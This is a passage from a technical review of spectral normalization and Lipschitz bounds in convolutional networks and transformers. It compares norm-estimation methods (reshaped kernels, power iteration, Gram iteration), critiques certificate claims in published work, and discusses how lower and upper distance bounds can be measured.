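‖R‖ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ k · ‖R‖

The lower inequality follows from considering an image that is zero everywhere except in one patch, chosen as the patch of length 1 that R lengthens most. The output at the centre of the patch has length ‖R‖, and the outputs at other positions can only add to the total length, so T lengthens this image by a factor of at least ‖R‖. The image must be at least as large as the kernel. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, derive the same inequality from the fact that R is a block of T with its columns rearranged.

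For the upper inequality, let p_i be the patch at position i of an image x. The squared length of the whole output is the sum of the squared lengths at all positions:

‖T x‖² = Σ ‖R p_i‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · Σ ‖p_i‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · k² · ‖x‖²

The last step holds because each pixel lies in at most k² patches, so its square appears at most k² times in the sum over patches. Taking the square root gives the factor k.

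A single-channel 3×3 kernel in which every weight is 1/3 reaches this factor. Its R is one row of nine entries, so the spectral norm of R is the length of that row, √(9 · 1/9) = 1. On a uniform image with circular padding, each output is 9 · 1/3 = 3 times the brightness of the image, so the true norm is 3. At the other extreme, a kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros around it copies its input, and both norms are 1, so the shortcut gives the same value for this layer as for the one that triples brightness.

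The error depends on how much the patches overlap. With stride s, each pixel lies in at most ⌈k/s⌉² patches (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), so the factor falls from k to ⌈k/s⌉.

| Layer | Largest possible ratio of true norm to reshaped norm |
|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution, any stride | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 1 | 3 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 2 |
| 7×7, stride 2 (first layer of ResNet-50) | 4 |
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1 |

A 3×3 kernel with weights of 1/2 in its four corners and zeros elsewhere reaches the factor of 2 at stride 2. When the stride is at least as large as the kernel, the patches don't overlap, so the reshaped norm is exact. This is the case for the 1×1 convolutions on the skip connections that shrink the feature map.

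A typical layer falls between the extremes. For independent random weights and many channels, the standard formula for the norm of a random matrix gives a ratio of

k · (√c_out + √c_in) / (√c_out + k · √c_in)

which is 1.5 for a 3×3 convolution with equally many input and output channels. Training can move the ratio in either direction. It rises when the kernels average over neighbouring pixels and falls when they concentrate on one pixel.

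### The effect on a residual branch

The errors multiply along a branch. Suppose a branch has two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, each with a reshaped norm of 0.9. The nominal branch constant is 0.9² = 0.81, for which the theorem would give a lower bound of 0.19. But each true norm can be as high as 2.7, so the branch constant can be as high as 7.29. For random weights, where the ratio is 1.5, the product of the true norms is 1.82, which is still too large for the theorem to apply.

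A block can also map all uniform images to the same output when its reshaped norms are small. Suppose the first convolution has nine weights of 1/9 and the second has nine weights of −1/9, again with one channel and circular padding. Each has a reshaped norm of 1/3, far below the ceiling of 0.9, so spectral normalization does not change them. The first convolution leaves a uniform image unchanged, as does the ReLU, because brightness is not negative. The second convolution reverses the image's sign. The block adds this result to its input, so it outputs x − x = 0 for uniform images of any brightness. Ruling this out for all kernels requires a ceiling below 1/3 on the reshaped norm.

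### Power iteration and its own error

Computing the norm exactly at every weight update would take too long, even for R, so spectral normalization estimates it by power iteration. One step for the reshaped kernel works as follows.

1. Take the vector u from the previous update, which has one entry per output channel.
2. Compute v = Rᵀu and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute u = R v and scale it to length 1.
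4. Use λ = uᵀR v as the estimate, and keep u for the next update.

Gouk and colleagues proposed a version of power iteration for the true convolution operator. It replaces multiplication by R with the convolution itself, and multiplication by Rᵀ with the transposed convolution, which backpropagation already uses to pass gradients through the layer. The vectors u and v become whole feature maps, and the procedure automatically accounts for padding and stride.

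The estimate λ cannot exceed the true norm of the matrix, because the norm is the largest value of uᵀRv over all vectors u and v of length 1. λ approaches the norm because each step multiplies every component of the vector by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value gradually dominates.

From a random start, the estimate for a large square matrix of random weights is about √((4n − 1)/(4n + 2)) times the true norm after n steps, or 71% after one step, 84% after two, 93% after five and 99.6% after 100. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports similarly slow progress on 100 random 2,000×1,000 matrices. Going from 10 steps to 100 reduced the error only tenfold, and some runs needed up to 5,000 steps to converge fully. The estimate was below the true norm at every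 step.

Training programs usually run just one step of power iteration per update. This can be enough because they keep the vector from the previous update and each update changes the weights only slightly, so the vector has time to settle over thousands of updates. But it can still lag behind when a new direction overtakes the old one. Suppose the stored vector points mostly along a direction with singular value 0.9, while another direction has grown to 1.2 but makes up only a thousandth of the vector. Each step increases that share relative to the old direction by a factor of (1.2/0.9)² ≈ 1.8, so the two components become equal after about 12 steps. Until then, the program estimates a norm near 0.9 and doesn't scale down the layer, even though its actual norm is 1.2.

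Power iteration converges most slowly when the two largest singular values are close together, but the error is then small too, because the estimate at worst stays near the second value for a while. This affects the operator version because a convolution's singular values change gradually with frequency, so the largest ones are close together. For a kernel of nine weights of 1/3 on a 32×32 image with circular padding, the largest singular value is 3 and the next is 2.96, and power iteration takes about 27 steps to halve the unwanted component. The reshaped kernel has only one row in this case, so power iteration finds its norm of 1 in a single step, but the convolution's actual norm is 3 times larger.

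The power iteration error usually shrinks by the end of training, because learning rates are small by then and the weights change slowly enough for the stored vector to converge. Anyone who wants to be sure can run a few thousand more steps on the finished network. Extra steps don't remove the reshaping error, because they still estimate the norm of the reshaped kernel.

The operator version needs more memory. Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*, point out that the stored vector is as large as the layer's input, which can be prohibitive for three-dimensional medical scans. They also warn that each step adds almost as much computation as another training pass. Gouk and colleagues expect only a small slowdown because the layer processes one extra feature map, not a whole extra batch. Both can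 be right, since one extra map adds little computation to a batch of 128 images but a lot to the batches of one or two that are common with such scans.

### Which version the methods and libraries use

DUE uses the operator version for convolutions larger than 1×1, an approximation that van Amersfoort and colleagues call a lower bound, though any unfinished power iteration gives one. The operator version would reach the exact norm if it ran long enough, but it has far more singular values to separate than the reshaped version.

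The public code for SNGP and DDU also appears to use the operator version, so the factor of 3 doesn't apply to these methods. The remaining error comes from power iteration. When the nominal norm is 6, the true norm is 6 or slightly more.

PyTorch's built-in spectral normalization and the Keras layer both flatten the kernel to a matrix and by default run one step of power iteration per training pass. They scale the norm of this matrix to 1 instead of applying a ceiling c, which leaves a 3×3 convolution with a true norm of anywhere from 1 to 3. Someone who rebuilds DUE with PyTorch's function and multiplies the result by 3 therefore gets convolutions with true norms of up to 9. Readers can learn little from a reported coefficient unless the report also names the implementation.

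### Padding and image size

As Runkel and colleagues point out, the same kernel defines a family of operators that depend on the image size and the stride, so it has no single norm. With circular padding on suitably sized grids, a 3×3 kernel whose weights are all 1/3 has a norm of 3 at stride 1, 1.67 at stride 2 and 1 at stride 3.

With zero padding at stride 1, its norm depends on the size of the feature map:

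| Map size | Norm with zero padding |
|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.94 |
| 8×8 | 2.76 |
| 16×16 | 2.93 |
| 32×32 | 2.98 |
| Limit for large maps | 3 |

Pixels at the edge of a feature map lie in fewer patches, so patches overlap less in a small map, where most pixels are near the edge. Under zero padding, the convolution's norm cannot fall as the map grows, because the matrix for a small map is a submatrix of the matrix for a larger one. If a network trains on small crops and then receives larger images, its convolutions may therefore have a larger norm than they had in training, although the increase is slight at ordinary sizes.

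Circular padding makes the norm much easier to calculate, because a circular convolution does not mix frequencies. Real networks mostly use zero padding, and the circular norm is usually a little higher than the zero-padded norm, but this is not guaranteed. For example, on a row of three pixels, a kernel that subtracts each pixel's right neighbour from it has a norm of 1.73 with circular padding and 1.80 with zero padding. The circular norm is lower because the kernel stretches alternating patterns most, and a ring of three pixels cannot alternate all the way round.

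A simple correction is to calculate the circular norm on a grid k − 1 positions wider in each direction. Zero-padded convolution is then the same as placing the image on the larger grid, applying the circular convolution and cropping the result. Placing and cropping cannot lengthen a vector, so the circular norm on the larger grid, which is 2 in the example, is an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded convolution.

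Runkel and colleagues use this kind of widened grid for depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. The norm of such a layer is at most the largest Fourier coefficient of any of its filters. A 1×1 convolution, whose reshaped norm is already exact, then mixes the channels. Normalizing both layers added only 2% to the training time of MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on ImageNet. A network built from these layers avoids most of the difficulty, but the Wide ResNet and ResNet-50 use ordinary convolutions.

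### Better estimates

To guarantee a lower bound on distances, the estimate of the spectral norm must never be too low. If it is too high, normalization shrinks the weights more than necessary, which may reduce accuracy but keeps the branch within its limit.

In 2019, Sedghi, Gupta and Long published an exact method for calculating the spectral norm of a convolution with circular padding. It applies a Fourier transform to the kernel, which produces one c_out × c_in matrix for each frequency. The spectral norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. A 32×32 map has 1,024 frequencies, so the method needs 1,024 singular value decompositions for one layer.

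Singla and Feizi's bound does not depend on image size. They reshape the kernel into a matrix in four ways, take the smallest of the four norms and multiply it by k. One of the four matrices is R, so one of their bounds is the upper inequality derived above. If a program already computes the norm of R, the fix that adds the least computation is to multiply that norm by k (or by ⌈k/s⌉ for stride s) before comparing it with c.

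Grishina and colleagues tighten the approach with a tensor norm. They treat the kernel as an array with four axes, for output channel, input channel, row and column. For each axis they choose a vector of length 1, and they multiply the array by all four vectors to get a single number. The tensor norm ‖K‖σ is the largest size that this number can have, and it satisfies

‖K‖σ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ k · ‖K‖σ

The tensor norm never exceeds the norm of any reshaping, so the upper bound it gives is at least as tight as Singla and Feizi's. The bound holds for both kinds of padding, and the amount of computation does not depend on the image size. The vectors have to be complex because they represent waves. Grishina and colleagues give an example where real vectors produce a value that is too low.

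For wide 3×3 layers with random weights and the same number of input and output channels, the tensor bound is almost exact, while the best of the four reshapings is about 73% too high. But for the kernel that copies its input, both equal 3, while the true norm is 1. Scaling that kernel to bring either estimate down to a ceiling of 0.9 would reduce the layer's true norm to 0.3.

The tensor norm also requires an iterative search, which can stop too early or settle on a local maximum. Grishina and colleagues advise restarting it several times. The search evaluates particular vectors of length 1, so its result can be below the tensor norm but not above it. The theorem guarantees an upper bound only for the exact tensor norm, so a bound computed from an underestimate may not hold.

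Singla and Feizi's bounds have the same weakness when the norms are computed by power iteration. In one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Delattre and colleagues found that the supposed upper bound was 2.03, below a reference value of 2.05.

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in that paper, approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. The Frobenius norm is therefore never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step replaces the matrix G with GᵀG (or its complex equivalent), which squares every singular value. After t steps, the method takes the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm. Repeated squaring quickly makes the largest singular value dominate the sum.

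The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9. Power iteration starts from an equal mixture of the two directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.957 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.966 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

A Gram step takes more computation than a power step because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. For convolutions, the Fourier transform produces small matrices, and a graphics processor can run the method on them in parallel.

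Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on trained networks. For each method, they multiplied the estimated constants of all layers and divided the result by the product from 100 steps of operator power iteration. These are their figures for ResNet-18.

| Method | What the computed number guarantees | Product relative to reference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator power iteration, 100 steps | Not above the true norm | 1 | 0.71 s |
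| Exact Fourier calculation | Exact for circular padding | 1.47 | 185 s |
| Four reshapings | Upper bound if power iteration has converged | 88 | 0.50 s |
| Gram iteration | Upper bound for circular padding | 1.47 | 0.039 s |

A factor of 1.47 over the network's 20 convolutions is an excess of about 2% per layer, and a factor of 88 is about 25% per layer. The exact calculation and Gram iteration agree, so their shared 2% excess comes mainly from the difference between circular and zero padding, and perhaps also from a reference value that is slightly low.

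That suspicion has some support. In *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) built the full matrix T for small random layers with up to 32 channels and calculated its norm directly. After 100 steps, the estimate from operator power iteration was still below the true value.

The 2024 paper also gives two upper bounds for zero padding. The first multiplies the circular estimate by a correction factor. For a 3×3 kernel, this adds about 4% on a 32×32 map after two squarings, and about 0.5% on a 224×224 map after five. On an 8×8 map, such as the last one in the Wide ResNet, the theorem allows only one squaring and the correction is 19%. The second convolves the kernel with itself instead of multiplying matrices, which gives an upper bound at each step without a correction. This version was the most accurate in the tests on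 small layers.

These bounds take little enough computation to use during training. In the 2023 paper, Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolution whose norm exceeded 1.

| Estimate in the penalty | Test accuracy | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.3% | 11 s |
| Operator power iteration | 93.3% | 95 s |
| Four reshapings | 93.3% | 38 s |
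| Gram iteration | 93.5% | 32 s |
| Exact Fourier calculation | Not completed | 6,750 s |

Every convolution ended at a norm of 1 with Gram iteration, while some reached 1.1 with the four reshapings. On ImageNet, where the images are larger and the rest of the training takes longer, Gram iteration added only 5% to the time per epoch.

Batch normalization largely cancels the norm limit in a standard ResNet-18, so the accuracy figures don't show that networks can have a true norm of 1 without losing much accuracy, which would contradict the usual argument for larger coefficients. The experiment shows that the norm of a convolution can be controlled accurately with moderate computation, but it doesn't measure how much a real limit on the branches would reduce accuracy.

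### Why the stricter norm did worse in GANs

Accurate norms may be practical to compute, but the reshaped kernel remains popular, partly because spectral normalization first became popular in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. In 2018, Miyato and colleagues stabilized this training by normalizing the discriminator's reshaped kernels.

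*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) compared normalizing by the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel with strict normalization by the true norm of the convolution. The reshaped version worked without tuning. The strict version gave worse images on CIFAR-10 because the gradients shrank toward zero as they passed through the layers.

Their explanation starts from a well-known rule for choosing initial weights. If a unit has N uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, weights with variance 1/N give its output a variance of about 1. Lin and colleagues prove that dividing a random matrix by its spectral norm gives its entries a variance of at most 1 over the matrix's larger dimension. For a reshaped kernel, that dimension is usually c_in · k², the number of inputs to each unit, so normalization happens to keep the weights near the size the rule recommends. They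 found that this relation held throughout training.

The true norm is larger than the reshaped norm, so dividing by the true norm makes the weights smaller than dividing by the reshaped norm does. For wide random layers the ratio between the two norms is 1.5, so ten such layers in a row weaken the signal by a further factor of about 58. Lin and colleagues conclude that the strict version needs extra tuning to avoid this. In networks with ReLUs and no skip connections, multiplying each layer's weights by a suitable constant would restore the signal.

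This result is a poor reason to prefer the reshaped norm for uncertainty estimation. An incorrect norm can work well for stabilizing GAN training, but the residual-block theorem requires the correct one. The networks it covers also have skip connections, which carry the signal and the gradient past the branch even when the branch is weak. The result may still help to explain why people who use the operator version settle on coefficients above 1. For wide 3×3 layers with random weights, a true norm of 1.5 corresponds to a reshaped norm of 1, so a coefficient of 1.5 in the operator version may be no looser than a coefficient of 1 in the reshaped version.

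### Estimates presented as certificates

Some recent work still treats an estimate of a Lipschitz constant from below as proof of an upper bound. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) build image classifiers with a robustness certificate, a proof that no input change smaller than a stated size can alter the prediction. The certificate is valid only if no layer's Lipschitz constant is underestimated.

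They scale each convolution either by the exact Fourier norm or by an estimate from five steps of power iteration, and state as a proposition that both keep the norm at or below 1. The proof assumes that this bound holds by construction. That is correct for the exact norm with circular padding but not for the estimate, because power iteration may return a number below the true norm, and dividing by it leaves the layer's norm above 1. With five steps from a random start, a wide layer with random weights would have a norm of about 1.08 after scaling.

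Another part of the same network uses convolutions with freshly drawn random weights, so power iteration can't start from a vector stored at an earlier update. Dhar and colleagues run two steps from a different random start for each image in the batch and average the results. These estimates are all too low, so their average is also too low, and it is no better than the largest of them. It therefore can't guarantee a norm of at most 1, though they describe it as a tighter bound that does. If the layer has equally many input and output channels, the estimate after two steps is about 84% of the true norm, so rescaling leaves the norm near 1.2.

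This certificate has another problem besides power iteration. Dhar and colleagues claim that a stack of blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of up to 2, still has a constant of at most 2. But the bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so the guaranteed bound for two such blocks is only 4. Gram iteration would correct the estimates for individual layers, but not this error.

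## Does the guarantee carry over to transformers?

The residual-block theorem does not cover standard transformers, even though their blocks have skip connections. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information across tokens, and feedforward networks, which process each token separately. In both SNGP papers, Liu and colleagues describe both transformers and ResNets as built from blocks of the form x + g(x), where limiting g preserves distances. But in their experiment with the language model BERT, they did not limit g in any block.

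### The one layer that SNGP normalizes in BERT

The experiment used a chatbot dataset, and the model had to sort requests into 150 kinds and recognize those that belonged to none of them. Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization, with c = 0.95, only to the pooler, a dense layer that processes the output of the last block. The pooler has no skip connection, so limiting its norm gives no lower bound.

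They left the other layers alone because they found BERT's pre-trained features "already competent in preserving input distance", and because more regularization might harm accuracy and calibration. They credit pre-training, in which BERT learns to predict hidden words. This is plausible, since predicting any word in a sentence requires keeping a lot of information about the others. But they report no distance measurements, and they then trained the model further on the 150 labels, which could merge the representations of sentences that pre-training had kept apart.

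The table shows their AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar request as more uncertain than a random familiar one.

| Output layer | Ordinary pooler | Normalized pooler |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.897 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.969 |

Normalization helped with both output layers, and full SNGP slightly outperformed an ensemble of ten networks, which scored 0.964. But on a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, normalization lowered the dense output layer's score from 0.757 to 0.733. The residual-block theorem can't explain the gains, because the normalized layer is not in a residual block.

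### Self-attention

Self-attention multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

This operation has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) credits the result to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih). Two tokens of one number each show why. Let all three weights be 1, and let the tokens be 0 and s. The first token's query is 0, so both its scores are 0, both its attention weights are ½, and its output is s/2. If the first token moves to 1/s, its score for the second token rises to 1, its attention weight on that token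 rises to about 0.73, and its output jumps to about 0.73 · s.

| s | Change in the first token | Change in its output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 23 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 231 | 231,000 |

Spectral normalization of the query and key matrices doesn't prevent this, because it only multiplies the scores by a fixed factor, which a larger s offsets.

The lower bound can fail too, even when every weight is within a ceiling of 1. With the query and key weights still at 1, a value weight of −½, and a skip connection, the inputs (0, 10) and (2.5, 10) both give the output (−2.5, 5) to seven decimal places. In the first input, the first token weights 0 and 10 equally, so attention adds −½ · 5 = −2.5 to its starting value of 0. In the second, almost all its weight falls on the 10, so attention adds −5 and the token ends at 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. A tiny adjustment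 to the second input makes the two outputs exactly equal.

On bounded inputs, the constant is finite because the derivative of attention is continuous. Castin, Ablin and Peyré study this case in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. A rough bound follows directly from the derivative. Suppose that there are n tokens of length at most R, that the three matrices have norms of at most 1, and that the network multiplies the scores by τ. The Lipschitz constant is then at most

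√n · (1 + τR²) + τR²

The factor √n allows for the case where all n tokens put all their attention weight on the same token. Moving that token by 1 then moves each of the n outputs by 1, a total distance of √n. The terms with R² come from the effect in the two-token example.

In BERT, a token's vector typically has a length of about 28 (the square root of 768, its number of dimensions) when it enters attention, and τ is 1/8. Liu and colleagues truncated their inputs to 32 tokens, which gives a bound of about 645 for a single attention head. The true constant may be far lower. But for this bound to guarantee a contraction, the value matrix would need a norm below 1/645, which would leave attention with almost no influence.

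The feedforward branch comes much closer to meeting the theorem's condition. It has two dense layers, whose spectral norms can be estimated without the reshaping error that affects convolutions. Liu and colleagues recommend a coefficient between 0.95 and 1 for these layers. However, the GELU activation between them has a slope of up to 1.1289, so even at c = 0.95 the branch's Lipschitz constant can reach 0.95² · 1.1289 ≈ 1.02. A coefficient below 0.94 would make this branch a contraction.

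### Layer normalization

Layer normalization rescales each token by the mean and variance of the token's own numbers:

output_i = γ_i · (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β_i

Layer normalization maps the tokens (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to the same output, because subtracting the mean removes the shift. It maps (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to nearly the same output, and the outputs differ only because of the small constant ε. Its lower bound is therefore zero. Batch normalization, by contrast, has a positive lower bound at inference unless some γ is zero.

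The upper bound is finite but large. When the numbers in a token are almost equal, the variance is negligible and the layer divides by √ε, so its Lipschitz constant is about the largest |γ| divided by √ε. With γ = 1, this is about 316 at the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵ and a million at BERT's usual setting of 10⁻¹². For a token with a variance near 1, the layer barely stretches anything. A trained network may never produce a token with negligible variance, but the theorem requires a bound that holds for every input.

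Whether the lost information matters depends on where layer normalization (LN) sits. Many transformers put it at the start of the branch, so the block computes x + g(LN(x)). The branch then gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), but the skip connection preserves the whole difference between them. The upper bound is harder to satisfy in this design. If layer normalization can stretch distances by a factor of 316, the rest of the branch needs a Lipschitz constant below about 0.003 to keep the constant for the whole branch below 1.

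BERT normalizes after the addition, computing LN(x + g(x)). Even if the skip connection perfectly preserves the difference between two tokens, layer normalization may then remove it, no matter how tightly g is limited. The proposition in the SNGP papers concerns blocks of the form x + g(x), so it doesn't apply to BERT blocks.

Layer normalization may do little harm to distance preservation in practice, because it loses only two directions per token. BERT also normalizes its tokens before the first block, so they already have a standard level and scale, and later layers don't necessarily merge anything more. But this argument only covers what typically happens and gives no positive lower bound.

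### Reading out one token

BERT's classifier uses only the last layer's output for a special classification token at the start of every input. The full output for 512 tokens has 393,216 numbers, and the classifier uses 768 of them. A continuous map that reduces dimension in this way must give some different inputs the same features.

Text is less exposed to this problem than images because the possible sentences form a finite and fairly small set. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 word pieces, so a 32-token input contains fewer than 480 bits, while 768 single-precision numbers can hold 24,576. There are therefore enough feature vectors for every such input to have its own, but possible photographs outnumber the feature vectors, so some must share one. A common vision transformer cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 768 values each and stores each patch as 768 numbers, so it need not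 lose any dimensions before the readout. The readout then removes at least 149,760 of the 150,528 dimensions.

The classification token also undermines the purpose of the skip connection. Its starting vector is the same for every input, so the skip connections at that position initially carry no difference between inputs. All differences have to arrive through the attention branches, which spectral normalization would weaken. If every branch output zero, the blocks would preserve every distance between sequences, apart from the effect of layer normalization, but the classification token would be identical for all inputs. A tighter limit on the branches therefore improves the theorem's bound for the sequence but can worsen collapse at the readout. Averaging all the tokens would let the other skip connections contribute, but it would lose any differences that cancel in the average.

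### Transformers with enforced upper bounds

Newhouse and colleagues redesigned the transformer so that every operation has a finite Lipschitz constant. They removed layer normalization, divided the attention scores by d, the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of √d, and divided GELU by its maximum slope. They also limited the weight norms after every training step. They measure the distance between two sequences by the token that differs most, so a bound on Euclidean distance could be up to √n times larger for sequences of n tokens.

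A small model trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token under a tight upper bound of less than 2. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. A tight bound was much harder to meet for a model with 145 million parameters trained on text from the internet.

| Model | Ceiling on weight norms | Upper bound L2 | Accuracy | Training tokens |
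|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

LipsFormer, an earlier design from 2023, replaces the components that have no Lipschitz bound but doesn't constrain the weights during training. Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline's accuracy only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data. They suspect that this bound is very loose, because the largest activation they saw in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This evidence is indirect, because small activations limit how far apart two feature vectors can be but don't show how much the network stretches a small difference.

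These are all upper bounds, but one of the design changes also implies a lower bound when the weights are small enough. In a network with N layers, Newhouse and colleagues replace x + g(x) with

f(x) = (N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · g(x)

If g has Lipschitz constant b, the reverse triangle inequality gives a lower constant of (N − 1 − b)/N per block. With b = 1 and 12 blocks, the stack has L1 = (10/12)¹² ≈ 0.11 and L2 = 1, a ratio of about 9. This ratio is slightly better than that of an ordinary residual stack with a branch constant of 0.1, because each block is the same kind of block with its branch divided by N − 1.

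The calculation should roughly apply to the model with a ceiling of 1, the least accurate in the table, because its activations are small enough for attention to meet the condition for b = 1. It covers the features of the whole sequence, not a single-token readout. At a ceiling of 16, a feedforward branch can have a constant of about 16² = 256, so the lower constant is negative unless the network has more than 257 layers.

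Such a positive worst-case bound still doesn't show how well a trained transformer separates its inputs. Liu and colleagues judged their BERT model by accuracy, calibration and detection scores, and Newhouse and colleagues reported upper bounds, accuracy and activation sizes. Testing distance preservation directly would mean normalizing the attention and feedforward layers themselves, then comparing distances between embedded inputs with distances between the features the output layer receives.

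## How can the actual bounds be measured, and what has been found?

For two different inputs x and y, a feature extractor h changes their distance by the factor

r(x, y) = ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

L1 is the smallest value that this ratio takes or approaches over all pairs of inputs, and L2 is the largest. Nobody can compute them exactly for a network of realistic size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that finding L2 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every network. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, even approximating L2 is too hard in general. Measurements therefore only estimate L1 and L2, and the usefulness of an estimate depends on whether it is too high or too low.

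For the image networks in SNGP, DUE and DDU, the lower bound L1 over all possible inputs is zero because the networks have fewer features than input dimensions. This bound doesn't need to be measured, but measurements can still show how much a trained network shrinks the distances between images that a detector might receive.

### What each method can prove

| Method | What it proves about L1 | What it proves about L2 |
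|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the constants of the layers | A value that L1 cannot be below, usually zero or negative | A value that L2 cannot exceed, if no layer norm is too low |
| Sampling pairs of inputs | L1 is at most the smallest ratio found | L2 is at least the largest ratio found |
| Singular values of the Jacobian at sampled inputs | L1 is at most the smallest singular value | L2 is at least the largest singular value |
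| Searching for the worst pair by optimization | L1 is at most the smallest ratio found | L2 is at least the largest ratio found |

Only the layer products can prove that the network preserves distances. The other three methods can only disprove a claimed guarantee, no matter how much sampling or searching is done.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) supplements the product rule for successive layers with rules for parallel ones. If two functions have Lipschitz constants a and b, adding their outputs gives a function with a constant of at most a + b, and concatenating them gives one with a constant of at most √(a² + b²).

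These bounds are valid but can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Together they multiply both numbers by 0.1, so L1 and L2 are both 0.1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0.01. Each is off by a factor of 10 because no input meets the worst case in both layers.

The lower product is rarely useful. ReLU has a lower constant of zero, so any plain network with a ReLU has a lower product of zero. A residual block contributes 1 − a, which is positive only if its branch is a contraction.

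Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the upper product is for a small image classifier with two convolutional and two dense layers. The product was 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find after adding 100 random perturbations to each data point. They then trained the same network with a method that raises the scores of the wrong classes in proportion to the computed bound, so the network can classify well only if the bound is small. The ratio fell to 1.42. The true constant is at least as large as any gradient found, so the product overestimates it by at most these factors. Spectral normalization caps each layer separately without penalizing the whole product in this way, so the product for SNGP or DUE is probably much more than 1.42 times the true constant.

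Estimates from sampled pairs err the opposite way, and in high dimensions they can be almost completely wrong. For example, a map on 3,072 numbers that deletes one direction and preserves all the others has an L1 of zero. But for a pair whose difference points in a random direction, the deleted direction contains on average only 1/3,072 of the squared distance. The smallest ratio among a million such pairs would be about 0.996.

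Sampling is better for estimating how common bad pairs are. If 10,000 independently drawn pairs of images all have ratios above 0.05, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of pairs from the same source have a ratio below 0.05. This limit doesn't apply to pairs from another source, such as unfamiliar images.

### Why the Jacobian is not enough

The largest singular value of the Jacobian, ‖J(x)‖, is the greatest local stretching around x, and L2 is the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, use this identity to estimate L2 from below by computing ‖J(x)v‖ for random unit vectors v. A single random vector can greatly underestimate ‖J(x)‖. If a Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and 3,071 of 0.1, a random vector typically gives about 0.2, while power iteration on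 the Jacobian would find the 10 in a few steps.

No matching identity exists for L1, because a function can map distant inputs to the same point without shrinking distances locally. For example, h(t) = (cos t, sin t) wraps a line around a circle, so inputs 2π apart have the same output. Yet its Jacobian has a singular value of exactly 1 everywhere, and it does not reduce the dimension, since it has one input and two outputs.

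| Distance between the inputs | Distance between the outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 2π ≈ 6.28 | 0 | 0 |

Based on its Jacobian, this function appears to preserve distances perfectly, but its true L1 is zero. Sampling pairs at distances up to 3 would give an estimate of 0.66. An optimizer that starts from such a pair and moves the inputs to lower the ratio would end at the colliding pair.

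Where the dimension falls, the smallest singular value is zero at every input and is not worth reporting. The usual substitute is the smallest of the remaining singular values, but that can mislead as well. Suppose two features depend on three inputs through

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

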